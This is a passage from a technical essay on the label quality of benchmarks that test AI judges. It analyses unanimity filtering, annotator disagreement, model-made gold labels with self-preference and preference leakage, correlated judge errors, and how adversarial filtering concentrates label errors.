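Xiong and colleagues used a looser rule for Multi-Crit, keeping a verdict if all three students judging a sample chose the same response, or if two chose it and the third declared a tie. After the joint practice session, they assigned each sample at random to three of the nine doctoral students, who had to keep ties under 10% of cases. The average kappa between pairs of students was 0.718 on open-ended tasks and 0.805 on reasoning tasks. The project leads then read the written justifications and removed samples with notable inconsistencies. Finally, they mainly kept pairs on which different criteria favoured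 different responses, and balanced the number of samples per criterion. The annotation took 289 hours.

Unanimity is attractive because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If each of three annotators chooses the wrong response with probability $e$, the share of wrong labels among the unanimous ones is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + (1-e)^3}.$$

The calculation changes if some items lead all three annotators to the same wrong answer. The last column of this table assumes that 5% of the candidate items do this, while errors on the other 95% remain independent.

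| Individual error rate | Items kept, independent errors | Wrong labels among those kept, independent errors | Wrong labels among those kept, with 5% shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 52% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| 30% | 37% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

The unanimity rule keeps every item that misleads all the annotators and discards many sound ones, so shared errors make up a larger part of the benchmark after filtering than before. These errors barely change the agreement rate. At an individual error rate of 10%, two annotators agree on 82% of items without shared errors and 83% with them. PrincipleBench, for example, includes programming tasks, where three people asked whether a response contains incorrect information could all miss the same bug because none ran the code.

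Errors that cluster on difficult items weaken the calculation, even if the annotators don't all share them. Suppose annotators never err on half the items and err 40% of the time on the other half. Their average error rate is 20%, but 5% of their unanimous labels are wrong, about three times the figure in the table.

A rule that requires three matching votes also accepts some undetermined items, meaning those with no single correct answer. If competent readers split evenly over an item, three chosen at random will all give the same verdict one time in four. If a fifth of the candidate items are undetermined in this way and each annotator has a 10% error rate on the rest, about 8% of the unanimously labeled items will be undetermined.

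PrincipleBench's second step, choosing pairs with opposite verdicts, removes most ties but is sensitive to small error rates when real differences are rare. In a pair where neither response repeats itself, the benchmark records a false winner if all three annotators wrongly flag the same response for repetition. If nine pairs in ten are like this and each annotator errs independently 10% of the time, false winners make up about 2% of the surviving pairs. With an error rate of 20%, they make up about 22%, because tied pairs far outnumber real differences. The actual figure depends on the fault being judged. Few people would misjudge whether a response is in the right language, but "awkward phrasing" leaves more room for error.

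Multi-Crit keeps an item if all three annotators vote for the same response, or if two do and the third declares a tie. Allowing the tie keeps more items but makes the labels slightly less accurate. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, declares a tie 10% of the time and is wrong 10% of the time. Requiring three matching votes would keep 51% of items, and 0.2% of those would have the wrong label. Also accepting two votes and a tie would keep 71%, and 0.6% of those would have the wrong label. The limit on ties may be a bigger problem, since annotators who reach it have to pick a winner even when they see no difference.

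### The case for discarding disputed items, and its cost

Benchmark builders often treat disagreement as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on two datasets in which people compared chatbot responses for overall quality. The paper counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and 24% diverged in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each.

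To find the causes, three of the researchers developed a list of ten categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, then labelled another 50 from each. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
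| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Most of the disagreements had a sensible explanation, and few seemed to be careless mistakes. The researchers agreed moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The two datasets have no written criterion, so these rates are not estimates for benchmarks that have one. A criterion such as "prefer the shorter response" would settle many of the disagreements about length. A written criterion would settle few disagreements when the request has two reasonable readings, or when the criterion itself asks for a judgment of taste, such as "prefer the more creative response".

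Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend that general evaluations by AI judges use only high-agreement items, and they give evidence that judges handle the others badly. They tested a judge with the Arena-Hard prompt, which they allowed to declare ties. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on one response. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. The judge's decisions therefore gave little sign that a pair was disputed. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a potentially harmful request or refuse, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. A developer whose model deliberately refuses such requests would lose points for a choice that some annotators supported.

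A benchmark without disputed items can still be hard. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots ignore a user's stored preferences when they don't suit the task, for example by leaving jokes out of a letter to a court clerk. It excludes cases in which the right choice might depend on a reader's society or culture. GPT-5.2 applied unsuitable preferences in 41% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 86%. When a prompt told the models to apply only suitable preferences, the rates fell to 22% and 13%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from a standard that the original prompt did not state.

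Disputed items are often the ones where the criterion is hardest to apply. Discarding them removes hard cases that a judge will still encounter in use, especially when it compares several drafts from the same model.

Discarding items on which annotators disagree also changes the mix of criteria. In the earlier table, requiring unanimity keeps 73% of items when each annotator errs 10% of the time, but only 37% when each errs 30% of the time. If a builder starts with equal numbers of items for an easy criterion and a hard one, the finished benchmark will have about twice as many for the easy one, and the average score will rise. Xiong and colleagues countered this by balancing the number of samples per criterion at the end, but balancing can't restore the harder cases discarded within each criterion.

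Xiong and colleagues' comparison of judges with people suggests that some criteria remain harder even after filtering. For each criterion, they compared the best accuracy of any proprietary model with the kappa between human annotators. They excluded efficiency on reasoning tasks, which depends largely on length, leaving nine criteria. The best proprietary judges tended to do better on criteria where people agreed more (correlation 0.73, $p = 0.024$). For open-source models, the correlation was 0.36 ($p = 0.344$).

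Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that proprietary judges follow human patterns of judgment more closely. Nine data points are weak evidence of a difference between the two groups, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, from about 0.1 to 0.9 for proprietary models and from −0.4 to 0.8 for open-source ones. The correlation could also arise because criteria with low human agreement have more wrong labels, which would lower even a perfect judge's score, or because those criteria are harder for both people and models.

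Independent slips can't account for much of the judges' error. If A and B are equally common and ties are set aside, annotators with an independent error rate of $e$ have a kappa of $(1-2e)^2$. The reported kappas then imply error rates of about 8% on open-ended tasks and 5% on reasoning tasks, and well under 1% of the retained labels would be wrong. The best judge on open-ended tasks, o4-mini, missed about 30% of them. Most of those misses must come from the judge itself, from misreadings that the annotators shared, or from items with no single right answer. (The builders had also chosen pairs on which three AI judges disagreed, which makes low scores more likely.)

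A benchmark builder can keep both clean labels and difficult cases by reporting a main score on the agreed items and publishing the disputed ones separately with their votes. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out high-disagreement samples and included only combined labels. Outsiders could study the disagreements only after Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual annotations.

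### Finding disputed items automatically

Collecting several votes for every pair is expensive, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict where people would disagree. A standard reward model gives each response a single score. One of theirs predicts an average score and a spread, and another predicts how likely annotators are to give each score from 1 to 5. If a response is likely to receive both 1s and 5s, the model flags it as divisive.

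Standard reward models had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, where AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of the new models reached 0.65, which is better than chance, but it would make many mistakes if a builder used it to delete items without looking at them.

It is more useful for choosing which items to inspect. The researchers used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge favoured compliance every time. Another eight were underspecified. In six of these, a model asked the user for clarification, and that model lost in five of the six.

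### Storing more than one answer

A builder who has identified a disputed item needs a way to record the dispute. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues compare four kinds of label in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the final version of their work on toxicity ratings. Suppose ten annotators read the two ankle answers under the criterion "prefer the clearer response". Three think only A is defensible, two think only B is, and five would accept either. When those five have to choose, one picks A and four pick B.

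| Stored label | Value for this pair | Credit for choosing A | Credit for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | B | 0 | 1 |
| Share of votes | A 0.4, B 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Answers that at least half accept | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Share who accept each answer | A 0.8, B 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The credits are one simple way to score a single verdict. The majority label is again B, although more annotators accept A. Storing the share of votes preserves the disagreement but still scores B higher. Only the acceptance rates show that most annotators consider either answer reasonable.

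The votes alone don't determine acceptance rates. If four annotators accepted only A and six accepted only B, the votes would also be 4 to 6, but nobody would accept both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, forced choices show which answers people find acceptable only if the instructions specify exactly what annotators should do when they find more than one answer reasonable. They recommend adding an option for such cases, with clear instructions for using it, or asking annotators to mark every answer they would accept.

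Their experiments covered 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. In the worst case, the judge chosen by its agreement with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the one their method selected. In a version of the toxicity test with eight judges, Mistral Small ranked first by the acceptance ratings but seventh by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice, but its decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

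The reversals occur because raters resolve the same doubt in different ways. Guerdan and colleagues estimated the probability that a judge that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When judges rated whether a summary was fluent, this probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

The existing datasets contained only forced human choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the acceptance ratings. They assumed that human raters resolve doubt at rates within the range the researchers had measured for the models. The results depend on this assumption, so the 31% shows how badly forced choices can mislead under plausible conditions. Measuring the usual size of the effect would require real acceptance ratings from people.

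Collecting ratings that let raters mark every answer they would accept need not be very expensive. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct the forced choices on the rest and select judges almost as well as complete data did. If a builder has only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of the judge's answers with that of the human answers. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human ratings to the judge's. It worked nearly as well as their own method as long as raters who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one less than about 20% to 30% of the time.

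Existing criterion benchmarks would need more votes per item to use these methods well. Three annotators choosing between A and B can produce only four splits, which is too coarse to estimate the distribution for a single item. Judges would also need a different task, because if both A and B count as correct and the judge must pick one, every judge gets the item right and it doesn't help to compare them. The tester must either let the judge answer that both responses are acceptable, or ask it many times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of human votes.

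Extra votes also don't correct a misreading that every annotator shares. Finding that error requires checking the response against evidence other than the votes, such as the result of running its code.

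## Labels made by models that are also tested

Language models, like human annotators, can share a misreading. When models supply the gold labels, a shared misreading is recorded as the correct answer, and any judge that makes the same mistake is marked right. RABench is the clearest case, because three of the four models that labelled it also appear in its results table.

### How RABench merges four rankings

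Yu and colleagues took RABench's prompts from RewardBench, an existing benchmark for reward models, and discarded its responses and labels. The ten models wrote new responses. Four labellers (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored each response from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle and ranked them all from best to worst.

An algorithm merges the four rankings. It starts from one labeller's ranking and removes as few responses as possible so that the scores of enough labellers, for example three of the four, support every remaining preference. It repeats this for each labeller's ranking, and the longest resulting ordering becomes the core of the gold ranking.

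In this invented example, the principle is "prefer responses with an encouraging tone" and the prompt is a question about a twisted ankle. Response P is warm, R is neutral and S is curt. Response Q opens with a joke about hopping, which two labellers find encouraging and two find flippant.

| Response | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Labeller 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
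| Q | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

All four labellers put P above R and R above S, but they split two against two on whether Q beats R and whether Q beats S. The longest ordering in which at least three labellers agree on every pair is therefore P, R, S. Leaving out Q removes both disputed pairs, but it also removes the pair of P and Q, where three labellers agreed that P was better.

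The published pseudocode, however, appends the responses it left out, including Q, to the bottom of the ranking. This gives P, R, S, Q, so R and S now rank above Q with only two votes out of four. The algorithm also stores the scores of the labeller whose ranking supplied the core, here Labeller 1. Those scores put Q second, although the stored ranking puts it last.

The pseudocode also counts a tie as support. If all four labellers give two responses a 4, either order has unanimous support, and the stored order is one labeller's choice. Ties must be fairly common, since anyone who gives ten responses whole-number scores from 1 to 5 creates at least five tied pairs. The pseudocode also checks each response only against its neighbours in the ordering. Labellers 1, 2 and 3 might put P above R, and Labellers 2, 3 and 4 might put R above S, but then only Labellers 2 and 3 are certain to support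 P above S.

The number of disputed pairs that remain can't be worked out from the total number of pairs. A complete ranking of ten responses has 45 pairs. RABench averages about 32 per ranking, so it lost some pairs through missing responses, tied scores or both. The training data for RewardAnything, which Yu and colleagues made by a similar method, average about 43, which is close to complete, as it would be if the algorithm put disputed responses back.

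### How a shared taste turns into points

When a criterion doesn't decide between two responses, a model may choose by its own preferences, such as a liking for bullet points or a cheerful opening. Suppose a labeller settles 10 of 100 items this way and labels the other 90 correctly. Two judges each get 72 of those 90 right. On the remaining 10, a judge related to the labeller matches its choice 8 times, while an unrelated judge matches it 5 times, as expected by chance. They score 80% and 77%, although they apply the criterion equally well. If the unrelated judge were slightly better and got 74 of the 90 right, it would still score lower, at 79%.

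In general, the relative's advantage is

$$\Delta = t\,(m_r - m_u),$$

where $t$ is the share of items that the labeller settled by taste, and $m_r$ and $m_u$ are the rates at which the related and unrelated judges match that taste.

A labeller tested against its own labels can have a much larger advantage. Suppose four labellers vote at random on pairs that have no right answer, and the benchmark keeps each pair on which at least three agree. One in five of the kept pairs will be unanimous and the rest will be three to one, so each labeller will have voted with the majority on $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 80\%$ of them. A labeller that repeats its votes in the test will therefore score 80% on these pairs, while a model that was not one of the labellers will score 50%.

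RABench's labels are far better than random. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a conventional reward model that was not used in the labelling, matched 71.4% of them. But a score of 80% is weaker evidence of good judgment for a model that helped produce the labels than for one that did not.

### Labellers and relatives in the results

Yu and colleagues report two measures of how well a judge's ranking matches the gold ranking. Accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. Kendall's $\tau$ is that share minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, accuracy should therefore equal $(1+\tau)/2$. The last column of this table applies that formula.

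| Judge | Connection to the labels | Reported accuracy (%) | Accuracy implied by τ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Labeller | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything-8B | Trained on similar labels | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Labeller | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Labeller | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Outside reward model | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | RewardAnything before training | 71.3 | 76.5 |
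| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Outside reward model | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Same family as a labeller | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Outside reward model | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The three labellers and the model trained on similar labels take the top four places. Overlap between labellers and judges could explain this result, but so could ability. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because the table includes no strong general-purpose model from outside the labelling panel. The other judges are small language models or conventional reward models, which learned a single unstated standard.

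Gemini's 72.8% is barely above the score of the best outside reward model, but this is only weak evidence against a labeller advantage because the figure probably understates how often Gemini agreed with the labels. The last two columns agree to within about a point for most judges but differ by seven for Gemini. The most likely explanation is that some of its answers were unusable, perhaps because they ran past a length limit or broke the required format, and were counted as wrong for accuracy but not for $\tau$. Its score of 36.6% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, the benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, also suggests this, since guessing would give 50%. On the usable answers, Gemini probably agreed with the labels about as often as DeepSeek-V3 did.

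GPT-4.1 Nano's low score is better evidence. It belongs to the same family as a labeller but did no better than the weaker reward models, so family membership alone isn't enough for a high score. Its general weakness could still mask a small advantage. It trails GPT-4.1 by 18 points on both RABench and RM-Bench, if RM-Bench's four subject areas are weighted equally.

RewardAnything had the most direct opportunity to learn the labellers' preferences. Yu and colleagues trained it on different principles and prompts from those in the benchmark, but labelled the training data by a similar procedure, without the human check. During reinforcement learning, 85% of the reward depended on how well the model's scores and rankings matched those labels, and 15% on its output format. It scored 10.6 points higher than Qwen3-8B, the model it started from.

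Shared taste is unlikely to explain most of that gain. At the matching rates from the earlier example, 80% for a related model and 50% for an unrelated one, it would have to decide 35% of all pairs. RewardAnything also improved by about 12 points on RM-Bench, where the labels depend on correctness and the four labellers did not help produce them. The implied accuracies suggest that nearly half of the gain on RABench came from producing usable answers more often. RewardAnything's near-tie with GPT-4.1 is less secure, because a one-point advantage for either model would change which comes first.

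### A comparison with human labels

Wang and colleagues tested RewardAnything on PrincipleBench, which has human labels, and it scored 73.5%, 8.4 points lower than on RABench. RABench's familiar labels may explain some of the gap, but the tests also differ in content and format. PrincipleBench covers faults such as incorrect information and missing requirements, while many of RABench's principles concern tone, style and structure. RewardAnything ranked whole lists on RABench but compared pairs on PrincipleBench, and some of those pairs came at the end of long conversations.

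PrincipleBench also gives credit only if the judge picks the gold response in both presentation orders, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this rule on JudgeBench, which focuses on correctness. RewardAnything scored 77.1% when the right response came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% when the judge had to pick it in both orders. The rule therefore lowered its score by 8.5 points from the average of the two orders. A similar drop on PrincipleBench would account for the whole difference from RABench.

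RewardAnything is the only model with a published score on both benchmarks, so it isn't possible to tell whether the models that made the labels lose more points under human labels than other models do. A controlled comparison would keep RABench's items and judges and change only the labels.

Testing a model on labels it made probably matters less when the items leave little room for subjective preference. For example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the items and labels in RPR but scored slightly below Llama 3 70B on them.

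### Panels that make the same mistakes

RABench's labellers come from four companies, so three can outvote the fourth when it makes a mistake. This works only if the models err on different items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption with nine judges from seven model families. The judges classified 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. In two of the datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

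Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges and converted the average, $\bar\phi$, into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges. On the main dataset, $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Shared difficulty explains little of this, since shuffling the errors among items of similar difficulty gave an average correlation of only 0.06. On RewardBench, the source of RABench's prompts, $\bar\phi$ was 0.44. Four labellers with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7 independent votes.

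When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those errors may be debatable, because many of the sentences are ambiguous and the human annotators disagreed. But even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Choosing judges from different companies lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.44 for pairs from the same company to 0.39 for pairs from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by 0.59 between GPT-4o and Claude. All three families are on RABench's panel. A judge may therefore share the labellers' mistakes even if it belongs to none of their model families, so comparing families is a poor way to tell which judges benefit.

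A judge can also lose points under panel labels for being more accurate than the panel. On RewardBench, the nine judges' majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. If the majority vote had supplied the gold labels, the best judge would have lost points wherever it was right and the majority was wrong. Kohli avoided the newer RewardBench 2 because some of its labels come from models, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude on factual questions, and the judges under test belonged to the same model families.

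Panels are steadier labellers than single models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges six answers to each of 650 questions. They measured how often a judge changed its verdict when two answers swapped places, and how far its preferences were from a coherent ranking. Panels improved on these measures by up to 15%. But neither measure would detect a misreading shared by all of a panel's members, because such a panel can still be perfectly coherent.

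### Favouring one's own writing, and one's students'

Some judges prefer text they wrote themselves, a tendency known as self-preference or egocentric bias. This bias could have directly affected RABench's labels. Yu and colleagues list eleven models used in their experiments, including three of the labellers. If the ten models that wrote the responses came from this list, at least two labellers ranked their own responses. Because the threshold is three votes, a labeller's vote for its own response is decisive whenever the other three labellers split two to one in its favour.

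Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied whether this favouritism extends to models trained on a judge's writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other on two existing question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

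Their leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its win rate when the other student's teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of the comparisons, while Gemini picks that student in only 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. Li and colleagues do the same calculation for the other student and average the two results. If the other student's result is also 20%, the leakage score is 20%.

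| Teachers and judges | Leakage with Mistral-7B students | Leakage with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in both pairings that include Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but three models are limited evidence for that. The low score for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that each judge scores the other's student fairly. It could also mean that the two judges score so similarly that they favor both students, which would still put an unrelated third student at a disadvantage.

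The size of the effect depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. These results are for Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting models.

| Relationship between judge and data writer | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
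| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The decline within a family is consistent with GPT-4.1 Nano's low score on RABench, since sharing a brand name seems to matter less than being trained directly on a model's output.

The judges mostly couldn't tell which answers came from their own students. When they had to pick the student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%. A small trained classifier could identify which of three students wrote an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did contain recognisable traces. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove these traces. Neutralising the style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format cut it to 9.8%. The bias was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming. RABench includes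 many principles about style, tone and structure, where a labeller's taste has the most influence.

The experiment differs somewhat from RABench's situation. Li and colleagues tested whether a judge favours a student's writing, whereas RewardAnything learned from the labellers' verdicts and then gave its own. In their closest condition, students learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimisation. Leakage was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the teacher's answers. These students still wrote answers instead of judging them, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how much a judge picks up the labellers' preferences from model-made labels.

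The clearest effect in RABench may therefore be on the labels. Any of the ten models that wrote responses could have been trained on a labeller's output, and the labeller might then rank that model's responses too high. A judge with the same bias would score well by repeating the error.

### What the human check could catch

Yu and colleagues required two people to approve every ranking, which should have removed many gross errors, but these annotators never ranked the responses themselves.

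Seeing an answer can bias people towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An annotator shown the ranking P, R, S, Q for the ankle question may accept that the joke in Q is flippant, but might have ranked Q second without seeing that ranking. How strongly anchoring affected RABench is unknown, because measuring it would require a second group to rank the same responses without seeing the models' answer.

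Having humans approve a model's labels would leave the model's taste in them even if the annotators weren't anchored by what they saw. If the orders P, R, S, Q and P, Q, R, S are both defensible, a conscientious annotator should approve whichever one appears, so approval doesn't show that a label is the only acceptable one. In the earlier example with 100 items, humans could approve all 10 labels that the model chose by taste, and the related model would keep its three-point advantage.

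The published agreement figures do allow a rough estimate of the errors that got through. By the earlier estimate, each annotator approved about 85% of the rankings, and both approved about 79%. Suppose they always approve sound rankings, a share $f$ of the candidates is faulty, and each annotator independently misses a fault with probability $m$. Then

$$f(1-m) \approx 0.15, \qquad f(1-m^2) \approx 0.206.$$

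Dividing the second equation by the first gives $1+m \approx 1.37$, so $m$ is about 0.37 and $f$ about 0.24. Both annotators would miss the fault in $fm^2$, or 3.3%, of the candidates, and these would make up about 4% of the surviving rankings. If the annotators also rejected some sound rankings, the figure would be lower.

That number is reassuring, but it depends on the annotators missing faults independently. If both annotators missed the same fault in another 10% of the candidates because the rankings were persuasive, those rankings would make up almost 13% of the finished benchmark, and the agreement figures would be the same. Each annotator also gave a single verdict on each whole ranking. A ranking of nine responses with two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order may look broadly accurate, but two of its 36 labels would be wrong.

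*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller check of the same kind. Two experts reviewed 50 verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 had given on single rubric criteria and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, or about 12% if the reviewers would notice only half of the errors in verdicts they were shown. Plesner and colleagues caution that the check was small.

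Annotators could also only approve or discard a ranking, not correct it. If an annotator thought Q belonged in second place, discarding the ranking removed the sound preferences among P, R and S as well. If the algorithm had left a response out altogether, annotators could not restore its missing pairs. The surviving pairs are mostly ones on which the models agreed, so few will be cases where people see a clear difference but the models' labels don't reflect it. A judge that handles those cases better than the labelling models therefore gets little credit for it.

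The time the alternative takes helps to explain why builders use approval. Feng and colleagues studied human workload and found that graduate-level researchers needed an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers of clearly different quality and 10.4 minutes when the answers were similar. At the faster rate, one person would need about five and a half hours to rank ten responses by comparing all 45 pairs.

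Human labels would also have faults. Feng and colleagues found that human verdicts on the harder material were inconsistent for 33% of pairs when the answers swapped places. But random human errors would lower all judges' scores by roughly similar amounts. Labels from a tested model can raise the scores of that model and of any judge that shares its mistakes, which is a bigger problem for a benchmark that ranks judges.

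### Testing the overlap

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that language models had labelled RABench and that it was not yet publicly available. In April 2026, the project page of Yu and colleagues offered the RewardAnything model and its software but still had no download of the benchmark. No relabelled version appears to have been published either, so outsiders can't check how often disputed responses were ranked at the bottom.

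If Yu and colleagues kept the four labellers' scores, they could test part of the problem without new annotation. When GPT-4.1 is the judge, they could rebuild the rankings from the other three labellers, and do the same for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini. If the rebuilt rankings lowered GPT-4.1's score as a judge much more than an outside judge's, its own vote had been helping it. As a related safeguard, Plesner and colleagues score trained models separately against three reference judges from different vendors before averaging, so readers can see whether a result depends on one judge.

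Leaving out a labeller's own vote would not remove mistakes that it shares with the other three. Removing those would require people to label a sample without seeing the models' rankings, with an option to mark both responses as acceptable. If three annotators each compared 200 pairs drawn from different rankings, they would need between 73 and 104 hours in total at the speeds Feng and colleagues measured, or roughly a quarter to a third of the 289 hours spent annotating Multi-Crit.

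## How filtering with models concentrates label errors

Builders also use models to decide which items a benchmark should contain. A benchmark on which every strong judge scores 98% can't rank them, so builders want harder items. An easy way to find some is adversarial filtering, which means running a judge over a pool of candidate items and keeping those where its verdict differs from the label. The verdict may differ because the judge misapplied the criterion or because the label is incorrect, and the filter keeps the item in both cases.

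### How 3% becomes 15%

Suppose a benchmark builder has 1,000 candidate items, 30 of which have wrong labels. The filtering judge picks the truly better response 85% of the time, whether or not the label is correct.

| | Candidates | Items where the judge contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 970 | 145.5 (the judge is wrong) |
| Wrong label | 30 | 25.5 (the judge is right) |
| Total | 1,000 | 171 |

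Wrong labels now make up 15% of the benchmark, although the filter added none. It removed 85% of the correctly labelled items but only 15% of the mislabelled ones. If $e$ is the share of wrong labels before filtering, $e'$ the share afterwards and $a$ the judge's accuracy, then

$$\frac{e'}{1-e'} = \frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Filtering with a more accurate judge leaves a higher share of wrong labels. At 95% accuracy, 77 items remain and 37% of them have wrong labels. If the judge guesses, the share stays at 3%.

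Undetermined items also accumulate, because a judge has no good basis for agreeing with their labels. If 100 of the candidates counted as correctly labelled were actually undetermined, and the judge contradicted half of their labels, the builder would keep 206 items, of which about 24% would be undetermined and 12% mislabelled.

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on correctly and incorrectly labelled items. If the judge misreads an item in the same way that produced its wrong label, it will agree with the label and the filter will drop the item. Filtering therefore concentrates the label errors that the judge doesn't repeat.

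### Evidence from other benchmarks

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested filtering on four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. For each model, the researchers trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the text and removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full version of one dataset, MNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%.

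Two of the datasets included the separate votes of five annotators. The stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators had agreed on the remaining examples, as the formula suggests. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They also found that almost every model fell in the rankings, often by several places, and none rose, when the filter used the same underlying model. They therefore advise against measuring a filtered dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

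Audits of question-answering benchmarks give a more direct view of the faulty items. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. In a set of 100 undergraduate questions, they reviewed 22 such cases. The question or reference solution was faulty in 18, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in three, and the model had made a real mistake in one. Keeping only the questions that the model failed would have raised the share of faulty ones from 18% to 82%. (The starting share may be higher, since the physicists reviewed only the failures.)

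Humanity's Last Exam is a closer parallel, because its organisers rejected submitted questions that leading models could answer. Ansari and colleagues excluded 86 of its 202 text-only physics questions as faulty, counting ambiguity and missing assumptions as well as wrong solutions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a separate review of 99 physics questions from the exam, in which 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. These rates are high, but hard questions are also harder to write correctly, and without an audit of the rejected questions it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

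Questions seem much more likely to be faulty when models agree on an answer that differs from the key than when they disagree with one another. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of medical questions without seeing how twelve tested models had answered. Of 445 questions where the four leading models disagreed with one another, it flagged 60 (13%), mostly as ambiguous and only four as having a wrong key. Of 94 questions where all twelve models missed the key's answer and at least eight chose the same alternative, it flagged 59 (63%). Clinicians would need to confirm these flags, because the reviewer may share the tested models' mistakes.

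### LLMBar's filter and repairs

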